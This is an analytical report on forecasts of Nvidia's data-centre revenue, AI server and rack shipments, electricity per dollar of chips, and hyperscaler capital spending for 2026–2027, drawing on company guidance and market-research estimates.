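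### Dollars per gigawatt

Converting revenue directly to electricity, without counting servers, would have been a more robust way to make the same forecast. At Rakesh's 2023 prices, an H100 server cost $250,000–300,000 and drew 10.2 kilowatts, or $25–29 billion per gigawatt. For a GB300 rack, Epoch AI cites an HSBC estimate of $3 million and a report that Apple paid $3.7–4 million. At 150 kilowatts a rack, that is $20–27 billion per gigawatt. From the H100 server to the GB300 rack, price and power draw both rose more than tenfold, but the price per gigawatt barely changed.

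At $20–29 billion per gigawatt, Rakesh's forecast of $300 billion corresponds to 10–15 GW, almost exactly de Vries's range. Nvidia's data-centre revenue of about $390 billion in fiscal 2027 corresponds to 13–20 GW, which is consistent with the estimate of about 16 GW from GPU counts. On this view, de Vries's figure was too low largely because Nvidia's sales grew faster than Rakesh expected.

The ratio could still change. Bernstein has warned that a Vera Rubin rack will cost $9.1 million as memory prices rise. At 225 kilowatts per rack, that would be about $40 billion per gigawatt. Applying the old ratio to Rubin sales would overestimate the electricity the racks need by 40% or more, still a much smaller error than counting racks as servers. De Vries stopped relying on server forecasts, and in a 2025 paper published under the name de Vries-Gao, he started from TSMC's packaging capacity instead.

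## Nvidia's own sales forecast to January 2028

Rakesh had to judge Nvidia's prospects from outside the company. Since late 2025, Nvidia has published its own long-range sales forecasts, in dollars rather than number of chips. In the latest, from November 2026, it expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, to roughly $740 billion. Nvidia knows its orders and supply contracts better than any analyst does, but it also benefits when people believe its forecasts.

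### From $500 billion to 75% growth

The first of these forecasts was $500 billion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin between the start of 2025 and the end of calendar 2026. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that November, chief financial officer Colette Kress said the company had "visibility" to that amount. This was expected revenue, only partly backed by orders, since Kress also called the figure a forecast and expected it to grow as Nvidia took more orders, such as a new Saudi agreement for 400,000 to 600,000 GPUs over three years.

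Some of the $500 billion was for products Nvidia had already shipped. Joe Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, recalled on the call that Nvidia had put this part at $150 billion, and Kress agreed. That left $350 billion for the next 14 months. The $150 billion must include networking equipment, because Epoch AI's data suggest that Blackwell chips alone had brought in only about $100 billion by then. Even with networking, the total comes to less than $130 billion, so Nvidia probably rounded up generously.

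In March 2026 Huang raised the figure to at least $1 trillion through 2027. Axios reported this as revenue from Nvidia's newest chips, but Invezz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang sees $1T AI chip demand by 2027* reported it as purchase orders for Blackwell and Vera Rubin (Nvidia's name for Rubin GPUs combined with its Vera processors). The two could differ because Nvidia might not deliver an order placed in late 2027 until 2028. Revenue seems more likely. In August, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon described the forecast as $1 trillion over three years and compared it with Nvidia's new revenue forecast, and Huang didn't correct him.

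In August, Kress forecast that Nvidia's total revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028 (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Analysts had expected 44%, according to *Nvidia prevê alta de 70% na receita para ano fiscal de 2028* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had never given guidance a year ahead. He thought it could now because customers have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years in advance, which shows Nvidia where its chips will go.

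Kress raised the forecast to 75% on 17 November. She was also interim chief executive by then, because Huang had resigned on 12 November (Mint, 2026). Tom's Hardware attributes the increase to stronger demand and extra manufacturing capacity that Nvidia expects to secure.

| Date | Forecast | What it measures | Products | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $500 billion | Expected revenue, partly backed by orders | Blackwell and Rubin | Calendar 2025 and 2026 |
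| March 2026 | At least $1 trillion | Probably revenue, though some reports said orders | Blackwell and Rubin | Probably 2025 to 2027 |
| August 2026 | About 70% growth | Revenue | Everything Nvidia sells | Fiscal 2028 |
| November 2026 | About 75% growth | Revenue | Everything Nvidia sells | Fiscal 2028 |

Rasgon estimated that the August forecast added about $200 billion to the earlier three-year total. The November forecast adds more. If data centres keep their current 93% share of revenue, Nvidia's data-centre sales would total about $1.27 trillion over fiscal 2026 to 2028. But this total includes older chips and processors sold on their own, which the $1 trillion figure may have left out.

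### What 75% means in dollars

The growth rate is measured against revenue in fiscal 2027, which doesn't end until 31 January 2027. Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the first quarter and $96.2 billion for the second. In the third, which ended on 25 October, revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the fourth, plus or minus 3%, and assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China.

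- Fiscal 2027: $81.6 billion + $96.2 billion + $115.8 billion + $130 billion = about $423.7 billion
- Fiscal 2028: $423.7 billion × 1.75 = about $741 billion

finanzen.at's *Nvidia Could Generate $741 Billion in Revenue Next Year* (2026) gives the same result. The 3% margin on the fourth quarter alone makes the range $735–748 billion, and "approximately 75%" adds more uncertainty than that.

Between August and November the forecast rose by more than the $21 billion that the change from 70% to 75% adds on the current base. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Kress pointed out the base had grown too. In the October quarter Nvidia sold $7.8 billion more than it had forecast, which by itself would have raised the August forecast by $13 billion.

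Nvidia's forecast implies that revenue growth would slow from an expected 96% or so in fiscal 2027 to about 75% in fiscal 2028, although the annual increase in dollars would rise from $208 billion to $318 billion. Because fiscal 2027 has a 53rd week, revenue per week would have to grow slightly faster, by 78%.

Nvidia's guidance of $130 billion for the current 14-week quarter works out to $9.3 billion a week, only 4% more than in the October quarter. To reach $741 billion from there, Nvidia would need steady growth of about 18% a quarter. Its sales in the quarter to January 2028 would then be around $234 billion, twice those of the October 2026 quarter. Nvidia grew by 18–20% in each of the last three quarters. Kress expects sales to hyperscalers to pick up as more Rubin systems become available, and Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments.

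### Supply commitments

The best evidence for the forecast is what Nvidia has agreed to buy. Supply commitments are purchases of components and manufacturing capacity that it has contracted for in advance. They stood at $119 billion at the end of April 2026, $279 billion at the end of July and $390 billion at the end of October. Tom's Hardware gives the schedule for the latest total:

| Period | Commitments |
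|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $69 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $26 billion |

The figure for fiscal 2028 almost exactly matches the production costs implied by the sales forecast. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72–73% that year, so $741 billion of revenue should cost $200–208 billion to produce. The match is partly a coincidence, since production costs include more than these purchases and some of the components will go into products that Nvidia sells a year later. But Nvidia is also buying ahead. At the margin it expects this quarter, $130 billion of sales should cost about $37 billion to produce, yet it has committed to $69 billion of purchases. Much of the difference will presumably go into stock for fiscal 2028, on top of the $32 billion of inventory it already held at the end of July.

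Kress told analysts in August that these commitments gave Nvidia confidence in its growth. They are more persuasive than a statement to investors because Nvidia may have to pay for the components even if customers change their minds. In November 2025, Nvidia reported that its commitments had risen 63% in three months, and its revenue doubled over the following year. This is only one case of revenue growth following a rise in commitments.

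The commitments are still a poor guide to the number of chips Nvidia will produce. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to memory supply over several years, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* had already put memory at more than half of the total. Memory prices have risen sharply, so some of the extra money will buy the same amount of memory at a higher price, and some will buy memory for later years. The commitments tripled in six months, but this doesn't mean that Nvidia plans to triple production.

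Commitments also fall by more than half after fiscal 2028, from $203 billion to $92 billion. If they were a sales forecast, this would imply a crash, because $92 billion of components would support only about $335 billion in sales at a cost of 27–28% of revenue.

But Nvidia hasn't finished ordering for fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028, so the $92 billion is best treated as a minimum. In April 2026, its commitments for all future years totaled $119 billion, which, if treated as a forecast, would have implied a collapse in sales in 2027. Six months later, its commitments for fiscal 2028 alone were $203 billion. If Nvidia had committed to much less than that for fiscal 2029 at the same stage, around November 2027, that would be a warning sign.

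### More money per chip

Forecasters can't apply the 75% directly to chip shipments, because Nvidia will earn more per chip in fiscal 2028, partly because of a price rise that takes effect in the first quarter of that year. Nvidia hasn't said how large the rise will be or which products it will cover. The company has been absorbing higher component costs to honour prices already agreed, and it expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to 71–72% this quarter before recovering to 72–73%.

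If component costs and the mix of products stayed the same, Nvidia would need to raise prices by less than 4% to bring its margin from 71.5% to 72.5%. The average increase is probably larger, because Kress expects memory to become even more expensive. If prices rose 10%, revenue growth of 75% would mean selling 59% more products.

The switch to Rubin has a much bigger effect. Nvidia now puts its revenue from one gigawatt of data-centre capacity at about $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Nine months earlier, Huang gave higher figures for the two older generations, $20–25 billion for Hopper and about $30 billion for Blackwell. Lowering them makes the increase to Rubin look larger.

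On either set of figures, capacity will grow much more slowly than revenue. If Nvidia sold only Blackwell in fiscal 2027 and only Rubin in fiscal 2028, revenue growth of 75% would mean 9% more gigawatts on the newer figures, or 31% more on the older ones. The real increase should be larger, since Nvidia is selling both generations in fiscal 2027 and will probably still be selling some Blackwells the year after.

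The DIGITIMES forecast of 11.7% growth in Nvidia's GPU shipments in 2027 is consistent with this. If it is right and data-centre revenue grows by 75%, revenue per GPU will rise by 57%. Some of this increase reflects Rubin GPUs being more powerful and Nvidia selling more networking equipment and processors with each one, rather than higher prices for the same product. Nvidia also expects its revenue from CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run alongside GPUs, to more than double, and some of these CPUs go into machines without GPUs.

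Nvidia could therefore meet its forecast while shipping only slightly more GPUs than the year before.

### Customers with their own chips

Many of Nvidia's biggest customers are also its competitors. Google rents out its TPUs and now also sells them. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) notes that these sales contributed to a 103% rise in Google Cloud's revenue. The investor Lior Prosor told Observer that Nvidia may lose some of the market for inference, which is running a trained model. OpenAI and Anthropic, in which Nvidia has invested, are designing chips too.

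Nvidia's results are consistent with some loss of share. In the October quarter, its sales to hyperscalers, the customers best able to design their own chips, grew by 71% from a year earlier, while sales to all other customers grew by 195%. This gap would be expected if hyperscalers were putting a larger share of their spending into custom chips, but it could also have other causes, such as neoclouds growing from a smaller base.

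Huang answered that custom chips are mostly built for one company's inference, while customers can use Nvidia's for any stage of AI work and in any cloud. He added that about half of Nvidia's business comes from neoclouds, governments and enterprises, which don't buy custom chips. He overstated how separate this half is from the hyperscalers, which Kress said on the same call were renting capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. If Google or Microsoft needed less of that capacity, neoclouds would need fewer GPUs.

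A more convincing reason not to worry about fiscal 2028 is that Nvidia can't meet the demand it already has. If one customer switches to its own chips, Nvidia can sell the freed GPUs to another that is waiting. Buyers can also use their own chips alongside Nvidia's. Amazon, which designs Trainium, is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs over the eight quarters to July 2028, equal to about an eighth of Nvidia's current output.

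Custom chips would hurt Nvidia more once supply catches up with demand. In November an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share, and Kress largely avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware. A price cut would reduce revenue without reducing the number of chips sold, the reverse of what Nvidia expects for 2027.

### A seller's forecast and its record

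Nvidia has reason to sound confident, because its forecast supports its share price and helps persuade suppliers to build factories. Huang was fairly open about this in August, saying he wanted customers, shareholders and suppliers to share the same view because they were all committing resources. If suppliers believe the forecast and expand, Nvidia can sell more, which makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling.

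Investors also tend to punish a company that misses its guidance, so managers often choose a figure they expect to beat. Nvidia's recent record fits this pattern. The table shows the four most recent quarters for which both the guidance and the actual result are at hand. The guidance comes from *Earnings call transcript* (an Investing.com summary), Nvidia (2025), Invezz and Nvidia's August results.

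| Quarter ending | Guidance | Revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $54 billion | $57.0 billion | +5.6% |
| January 2026 | $65 billion | $68.1 billion | +4.8% |
| April 2026 | about $78 billion | $81.6 billion | +4.6% |
| October 2026 | $108 billion | $115.8 billion | +7.3% |

Nvidia's revenue forecasts for the January and October 2026 quarters had a margin of plus or minus 2%, and revenue was well above the top of the range both times. In the July quarter, which is missing from the table, revenue was $96.2 billion, compared with the $92.2 billion analysts had expected, according to Fortune (2026). If Nvidia beats its current guidance by 5%, fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $430 billion, and 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to $753 billion.

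Quarterly guidance is fairly easy to meet, though, since Nvidia has already ordered most of the parts and knows most of the buyers. Its forecast of $350 billion from Blackwell and Rubin between late October 2025 and the end of 2026 is a better test. Data-centre revenue came to about $334 billion in the first twelve months of that period. At the pace of current guidance, Nvidia will add about $83 billion by 31 December. Subtracting a few billion for older chips leaves around $410 billion, about a sixth more than it forecast.

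Nvidia's forecasts have been too low at both short and longer range, and $741 billion could easily be too low as well. But Nvidia made all of these forecasts when demand exceeded supply. They show that it is good at estimating, or slightly underestimating, how much it can deliver, but not that it would notice in time if customers were about to cut back.

The forecast's weakest point is its assumption that customers will buy everything Nvidia can make, since Nvidia set the figure according to supply. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of sales, which on the current base would be $847 billion. Customers could cut those plans by $106 billion, or an eighth, before Nvidia's sales fell short of $741 billion. The real margin may be smaller, because customers who expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need, and Nvidia expects about a quarter of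 next year's business to come from AI labs that it helps to finance, partly through guarantees.

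## Market researchers' counts of AI servers and racks

Nvidia forecasts its sales in dollars, but market-research firms also count the machines that the chips go into. Their forecast growth rates are lower than Nvidia's. UDN's *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%* reports that TrendForce expects worldwide AI server shipments to grow by 32.2% in 2026 and nearly 36% in 2027. IDC, an American firm, expects about 12% more servers of all kinds in 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is on course to double in fiscal 2027. These figures can all be right because the average server now costs much more than it did a year ago.

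### Where the counts come from

TrendForce publishes its growth rates for free but sells its detailed tables. One of its paid reports, the *Server Market Bulletin* (2026), covers quarterly shipments and the chip plans of individual American and Chinese cloud companies.

TrendForce also considers the supply of components and the progress of the contract manufacturers that assemble the racks. Evertiq's *Extended lead times for key components weigh on server growth* (2026) reports that in April 2026 TrendForce cut its growth forecast for all servers from nearly 20% to about 13% because lead times for power-management chips were rising from 21–26 weeks to 35–40. It left its AI server forecast at about 28% because suppliers were serving AI servers first. In March it had warned that shipments of Nvidia's VR200 racks would depend on the manufacturers' progress, according to UDN's *TrendForce：2030年ASIC將占整體AI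 server的出貨比例近40%*.

TrendForce's forecast probably depends most on buyers' plans. Nvidia's forecast relies on the plans of many of the same buyers, so the two aren't independent. If a few large companies cut their planned purchases, both forecasts would be too high.

IDC tracks server sellers' revenue as well as units, and it states its assumptions more openly. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026), updated in October, assumes that hyperscalers will spend what they have announced, roughly double their 2025 level, and that memory prices will keep rising until at least the second half of 2027. The spending assumption is the weaker of the two, and IDC lists a hyperscaler pullback because of poor returns among its main risks.

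TrendForce's definition of a server is unclear. It may count each of the 18 trays in an NVL72 rack as a server, as DIGITIMES seems to. It almost certainly doesn't count the whole rack as one, because its count would then have fallen when Nvidia switched from eight-GPU boxes to racks. TrendForce values the AI servers of 2026 at about $479 billion. Dividing that by DIGITIMES's 2.37 million high-end servers gives about $202,000 each, close to one-eighteenth of the price of a $4 million rack.

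Definitions also affect growth rates. Unnamed institutional analysts cited in UDN's *AI 伺服器 2027需求續強 法人估全球出貨量年增24%* explicitly count trays and expect AI server shipments to grow 77% in 2027, to 5.5 million. That is more than twice TrendForce's growth rate for the same year, though the analysts may also be more optimistic.

### Mostly upward revisions

The table shows how TrendForce's forecasts for growth in AI server shipments have changed.

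| Date of forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 24% | over 20% | |
| January 2026 | 24.2% | 28.3% | |
| April and June 2026 | | about 28% | |
| August 2026 | | nearly 31% | |
| October 2026 | | 32.2% | nearly 36% |
| November 2026 | | | 36% |

The first row includes a slight cut to the 2025 figure, which TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) attributed to restrictions on selling the H20 to China and short delays to new Blackwell products. TrendForce then raised its 2026 forecast three times in a year. For the August increase, its *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) cited stronger orders for Nvidia's racks, new custom chips at Google and Amazon, and faster deployment of domestic chips in China. The latest forecast for 2027, reported in UDN's *2027科技產業大預測／全球AI server出貨量年增36%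 增幅優於2026年*, comes with a warning that the economy or geopolitics could change it.

TrendForce's forecasts for servers of all kinds varied more. In January it expected 12.8% growth for 2026. It later raised that to nearly 20%, then lowered it to about 13% in April. By July, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) put growth at 17%.

TrendForce predicted fairly well how many AI servers companies would buy but badly underestimated what they would cost. In October 2025 it expected AI server revenue to grow by a little over 30% in 2026. IDC now expects revenue from all servers to grow by 54%, and TrendForce says AI servers account for about three-quarters of the total. For AI server revenue to grow by only 30%, revenue from ordinary servers would have to more than triple in a year.

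### The custom-chip share

TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) projected that GPU servers would make up 69.7% of AI server shipments in 2026 and custom-chip servers 27.8%. The rest use reprogrammable chips called FPGAs. In 2025 the GPU and custom-chip shares were 75.9% and 20.9%, according to ServerNews' *TrendForce*. If total shipments grow 28.3%, these shares mean that GPU server shipments would grow about 18% and custom-chip server shipments about 71%.

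In April, TrendForce trimmed its estimate of the custom-chip share to around 27% because Meta and Amazon were still testing and tuning their chips. It expects the share to approach 40% by 2030.

Buyers differ widely in their mix of GPU servers and custom-chip servers. Google is the only large cloud company that is adding more custom-chip servers than GPU servers, according to EMSNow's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026*. GPUs make up nearly 60% of Amazon's new AI servers, and Meta still relies mainly on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

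### Why revenue can double with so few extra servers

The growth formula for chips also works for servers. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is doubling while the number of GPU servers grows by about 18%, so Nvidia must be earning about 70% more per GPU server (2 ÷ 1.18). Pricier racks explain part of this increase. Sales of networking equipment and a shift away from small, cheap machines, which also count as servers, probably explain much of the rest.

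Forecasts for the Taiwanese contract manufacturer Quanta show the same pattern. S&P Global (2026) reports forecasts that Quanta's server revenue will rise by 103% in 2026 and its average selling price by 75%, which implies only 16% more servers. The table compares these figures with the forecasts from IDC and TrendForce, all as multiples of the previous year's level.

| Product and year | Units | Revenue | Revenue per unit |
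|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers, 2025 | 1.24 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| All servers, 2026 | 1.12 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| Quanta's servers, 2026 | 1.16 | 2.03 | 1.75 |
| AI servers, 2027 | 1.36 | 1.92 | 1.41 |

IDC's total grows more slowly than Nvidia's revenue because it includes ordinary servers. IDC also splits the market by type of processor. Nvidia's racks fall into the "non-x86" group, since their CPUs use the Arm design rather than the x86 design common in ordinary servers. Revenue from this group grows by 101% in 2026, from $155 billion to $312 billion, which is almost exactly Nvidia's growth rate. (The group also includes some ordinary servers with Arm processors.)

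Some of the extra revenue per server comes from higher prices. TrendForce (2026) expects contract prices for server memory to rise by about 270% in 2026, after a 64% increase in the second half of 2025.

But new servers are also faster. In June, when TrendForce still expected 28% more AI servers in 2026, it estimated the computing power that the five largest American cloud companies would get from Nvidia's racks. EMSNow's *Aggressive Procurement of NVIDIA GB and Rubin Racks by North American CSPs* reports growth of 56% in the 16-bit arithmetic typical of training and 122% in the 4-bit arithmetic used for inference. The absolute figures must contain an error, because a few dozen racks could supply the 37 exaflops given for 2025, but the growth rates could still be right.

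The gap should widen in 2027 as Rubin replaces Blackwell. According to Bernstein figures that 卜 reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, a Vera Rubin rack has 3.5 times the 8-bit computing power of a Blackwell rack. If Nvidia's partners shipped only Blackwell racks in 2026 and 50% more racks in 2027, 70% of them Rubin, the average rack would be 2.75 times as powerful, and the computing power shipped in racks would grow about fourfold.

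### The forecast of $710 billion for NVL72 racks

In August, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) forecast that the output value of NVL72 racks would exceed $710 billion in 2027, 214% more than in 2026. TrendForce expects the number of racks to grow by more than 50% and the average price of a Vera Rubin system to be about double that of a GB300.

TrendForce's announcement does not include a number of racks, but one can be estimated from rack prices. Tom's Hardware cites Morgan Stanley's estimates of about $4 million for a GB300 rack and $7.8 million for a VR200 rack. If every rack in 2027 were a VR200, $710 billion would buy about 91,000. But TrendForce expects demand for the GB300 to stay strong through the first half of that year. If 30% of the racks were GB300s, the average price would be about $6.7 million, and the same amount would buy about 107,000 racks.

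We can also estimate the 2027 figure by starting from 2026. Growth of 214% puts the value of the 2026 racks at about $226 billion, or about 56,500 racks at $4 million each. Adding 50% gives about 85,000 racks in 2027. The table converts these results to GPUs, at 72 per rack, and compares them with the 12 million GPUs implied by Rakesh's 2023 forecast. It also includes two direct forecasts of rack shipments, from Nomura and from the unnamed analysts in UDN.

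| Basis | Racks in 2027 | GPUs | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomura's forecast | 75,000 | 5.4 million | 45% |
| 2026 value at $4 million per rack, plus 50% | 85,000 | 6.1 million | 51% |
| $710 billion, all VR200 | 91,000 | 6.6 million | 55% |
| Unnamed analysts' forecast | 101,000 | 7.3 million | 61% |
| $710 billion, 30% GB300 | 107,000 | 7.7 million | 64% |

By any of these methods, NVL72 racks will contain roughly half to two-thirds of the GPUs that the 2023 forecast implied. Nvidia's total will be higher because it also sells GPUs in smaller machines. DIGITIMES's forecast of 8.6 million includes GPUs in both the racks and the smaller machines.

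The conversion from dollars to racks depends heavily on price, and price quotes vary a lot. At Bernstein's $9.1 million per Vera Rubin rack, $710 billion would buy only 78,000 racks, or 5.6 million GPUs. Bernstein's estimate is higher than Morgan Stanley's largely because of memory and storage, which Bernstein puts at $3.2 million a rack, compared with about $2 million at older prices. A source told Tom's Hardware that GB300 racks configured for inference cost $6–6.5 million and VR200 racks $5–7 million. If those prices were typical, the price of a rack would not double from GB300 to VR200.

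The $710 billion is probably too high. In October TrendForce forecast that all AI servers would be worth nearly $920 billion in 2027, which would leave only about $210 billion for AI servers other than NVL72 racks, down from $253 billion in 2026 by the same subtraction. Yet the analysts in UDN expect shipments of Google's TPU servers to rise by 117% and those of AMD's servers to rise more than twelvefold. IDC's forecast of $447 billion for all non-x86 servers in 2027 is also hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast.

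Nomura's 75,000 racks would be worth about $500 billion at the mixed price of $6.7 million per rack, which is much closer to IDC's figure and leaves room for other AI servers to grow. TrendForce may have used a broader definition of output value in August than in October, but anyone using the $710 billion to estimate GPU shipments should treat the result as an upper limit.

In November, Nomura cut its 2026 forecast from 62,000 racks to 60,000 and raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 to 75,000, EconoTimes reported. It attributed the cut to poor yields of HBM4 (the newest high-bandwidth memory), a shortage of packaging capacity at TSMC and difficulty cooling Rubin racks. It moved some racks from late 2026 to early 2027, but its total for the two years rose from 128,000 to 135,000.

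IDC expects growth in the server market to slow after 2027. It forecasts that revenue will grow 45.5% in 2027, to just over $1 trillion, and reach $1.58 trillion in 2030, which implies average growth of about 16% a year from 2028 to 2030. IDC attributes the slowdown to the market's larger base, which is a reason to expect lower percentages but doesn't explain why they should fall so far.

### When to count machines

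Unit counts are most useful to the companies that build and house servers. A contract manufacturer needs to know how many racks it must assemble, and a supplier of the management chip in each server sells more chips when more servers are built, whatever the price of the GPUs inside. Inspectors checking where machines have gone would also need unit counts.

Racks are currently a better unit than servers for estimating chip shipments, because GB300 and VR200 racks both hold 72 GPUs. Nomura's forecast of 25% more racks in 2027 therefore means 25% more GPUs in racks.

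## Forecasts of capital spending by the largest cloud companies

TrendForce's and Nvidia's forecasts both depend on what a few cloud companies plan to buy. These companies report their capital expenditure every quarter and usually announce a plan for the year, so forecasters treat this spending as an early sign of demand for chips. As of late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $720–740 billion that year. Forecasts for 2027 vary widely, from $801 billion to $1.66 trillion, largely because they cover different companies.

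### From capex to chips

Total capex is a loose guide to chip sales. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), these four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers were $60.1 billion in its October quarter, or about 26% of that spending, compared with about 33% a year before. The quarters don't line up exactly, and Nvidia may define hyperscalers differently. The five companies' spending rose 118% over the year while Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers rose 71%, so a forecast that assumed a constant share would have overestimated those sales.

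Microsoft gives the clearest breakdown of its capex. It separates long-lived assets, such as data-centre sites, from short-lived ones, which are mainly CPUs and GPUs (Microsoft, 2026). In the September quarter of 2025, short-lived assets made up roughly half of its $34.9 billion of capex, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). A year later they made up about three-quarters of $45.2 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). Total capex therefore grew by 30%, while spending on short-lived assets grew by about 94%, from roughly $17.5 billion to $33.9 billion. Short-lived assets also include ordinary servers and storage, so spending on AI chips was lower than these figures.

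TrendForce's figures give a rough upper limit on the share of capex that nine large cloud companies spend on AI servers. TrendForce values all the AI servers shipped worldwide in 2026 at $479 billion, half of the $957 billion in capex it expects from the nine. Other companies buy AI servers too, so the nine probably spend less than half of their capex on them. The same calculation gives a limit of about 60% for 2027.

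Capex gives only limited advance warning of chip shipments. Companies secure buildings and power years before they need chips, but they buy most servers close to delivery. If a chip goes to a contract manufacturer first, it can appear in Nvidia's revenue before it appears in a cloud company's capex. The useful early signals are therefore spending plans and spending on sites, not the latest quarter's spending on servers.

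UDN reports that some component suppliers now demand payment in advance, so buyers spend cash earlier without receiving the parts any sooner. In its largest regions, Microsoft has cut the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use by nearly half. This brings computing power into use sooner but doesn't increase the number of chips Microsoft buys.

### The companies' plans for 2026

In February, *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) put the four companies' combined plans at about $650 billion. The article's individual figures add up to only $625 billion, even at the top of each range. The Microsoft figure was an analysts' projection for its fiscal year to June, so the $650 billion total presumably allows for higher spending over the calendar year.

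TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) gives the ranges that Alphabet and Meta announced before and after their spring increases. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the plans as of late October.

| Company | February | Spring | Late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion |
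| Amazon | $200 billion | $200 billion | about $220 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $105 billion (year to June) | $190 billion | about $170 billion |
| Total | about $650 billion | $695–725 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft has lowered its plan since the spring, first to $175 billion and then to about $170 billion. Martin (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* that the company spent $45.2 billion on capex in the September quarter, after telling investors in July to expect more than $50 billion. Weak demand probably didn't cause the shortfall, because sales at Azure, its cloud business, grew by 48% and Microsoft expected slightly faster growth the next quarter. A year earlier, it spent more than it had predicted, $34.9 billion instead of $30 billion.

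### Forecasts for 2027

Citi's forecast has the lowest total, $801 billion, but covers only three companies: Alphabet ($308 billion), Amazon ($288 billion) and Meta ($205 billion). TradingPedia (2026) reports that Citi made this forecast just before the July results, so it predates Alphabet's latest increase. Morgan Stanley's forecast has the highest total, about $1.66 trillion for large cloud companies and specialist data-centre operators, according to *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* (2026). Morgan Stanley doesn't count leased sites.

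The forecasts look more alike when converted to cover the same five companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Analysts' August estimates in Mint (2026) imply that these five will spend $799 billion in 2026. Citi's forecast is 43% above the late-October plans of the three companies it covers. If Microsoft and Oracle also increased their spending by 43%, the total for the five would be about $1.14 trillion.

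TrendForce forecasts that the five American companies, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu will together spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027. The five American companies accounted for nearly 90% of its August forecast for 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). At that share, they would spend about $1.38 trillion in 2027. If they instead spent 60% more than the $799 billion that analysts expect for 2026, their total would be $1.28 trillion.

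| Forecast | Companies covered | 2027 capex | Converted to the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus, August | Major data-centre operators, apparently the five | over $1 trillion | over $1 trillion |
| Dan Ives, November | The five without Oracle | over $1 trillion | over $1.1 trillion |
| Citi, July | Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | $801 billion | about $1.14 trillion |
| TrendForce, October | The five and four Chinese companies | over $1.5 trillion | $1.28–1.38 trillion |

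Asianet Newsable's *Dan Ives Sees Cash Flow Rebound In MSFT, META, GOOGL, AMZN* reports the estimate from Ives, a technology analyst. The credit-rating firm Moody's also expects more than $1 trillion in spending, from the five companies and CoreWeave, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers the six largest hyperscalers. "More than $1 trillion" is a minimum, so these forecasters may disagree with TrendForce less than the table suggests.

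TrendForce's figure may still be too high because its 2026 base looks high. If the five American companies account for 90% of the $957 billion, they will spend about $861 billion in 2026. They spent $330 billion in the first half and about $230 billion in the September quarter, so they would have to spend roughly $300 billion in the December quarter, 31% more than in the September quarter. Microsoft expects its spending to rise only about 11%, to a little over $50 billion. TrendForce may be counting leases that the quarterly figures exclude, but these wouldn't explain the whole difference if Microsoft is typical. Its leases and other adjustments added about $6 billion to the $39 billion it spent on property and equipment in the September quarter.

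### How much of the growth is higher prices

Infocom (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed most of the $10 billion increase in the company's 2026 capital spending range this spring to component costs, especially memory. More than $5 billion of the increase would therefore buy no extra equipment. Microsoft's spring plan included about $25 billion for higher component costs. Without that amount, its planned capital spending would have grown by about 100% for the year instead of 130%.

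Rising prices also affect the forecasts for 2027. In October, TrendForce raised its growth forecast from 50% to 60% because it expected higher server prices, higher quotes for scarce components and more prepayments. The extra ten percentage points amount to about $96 billion, but none of the three reasons implies that companies will buy more chips.

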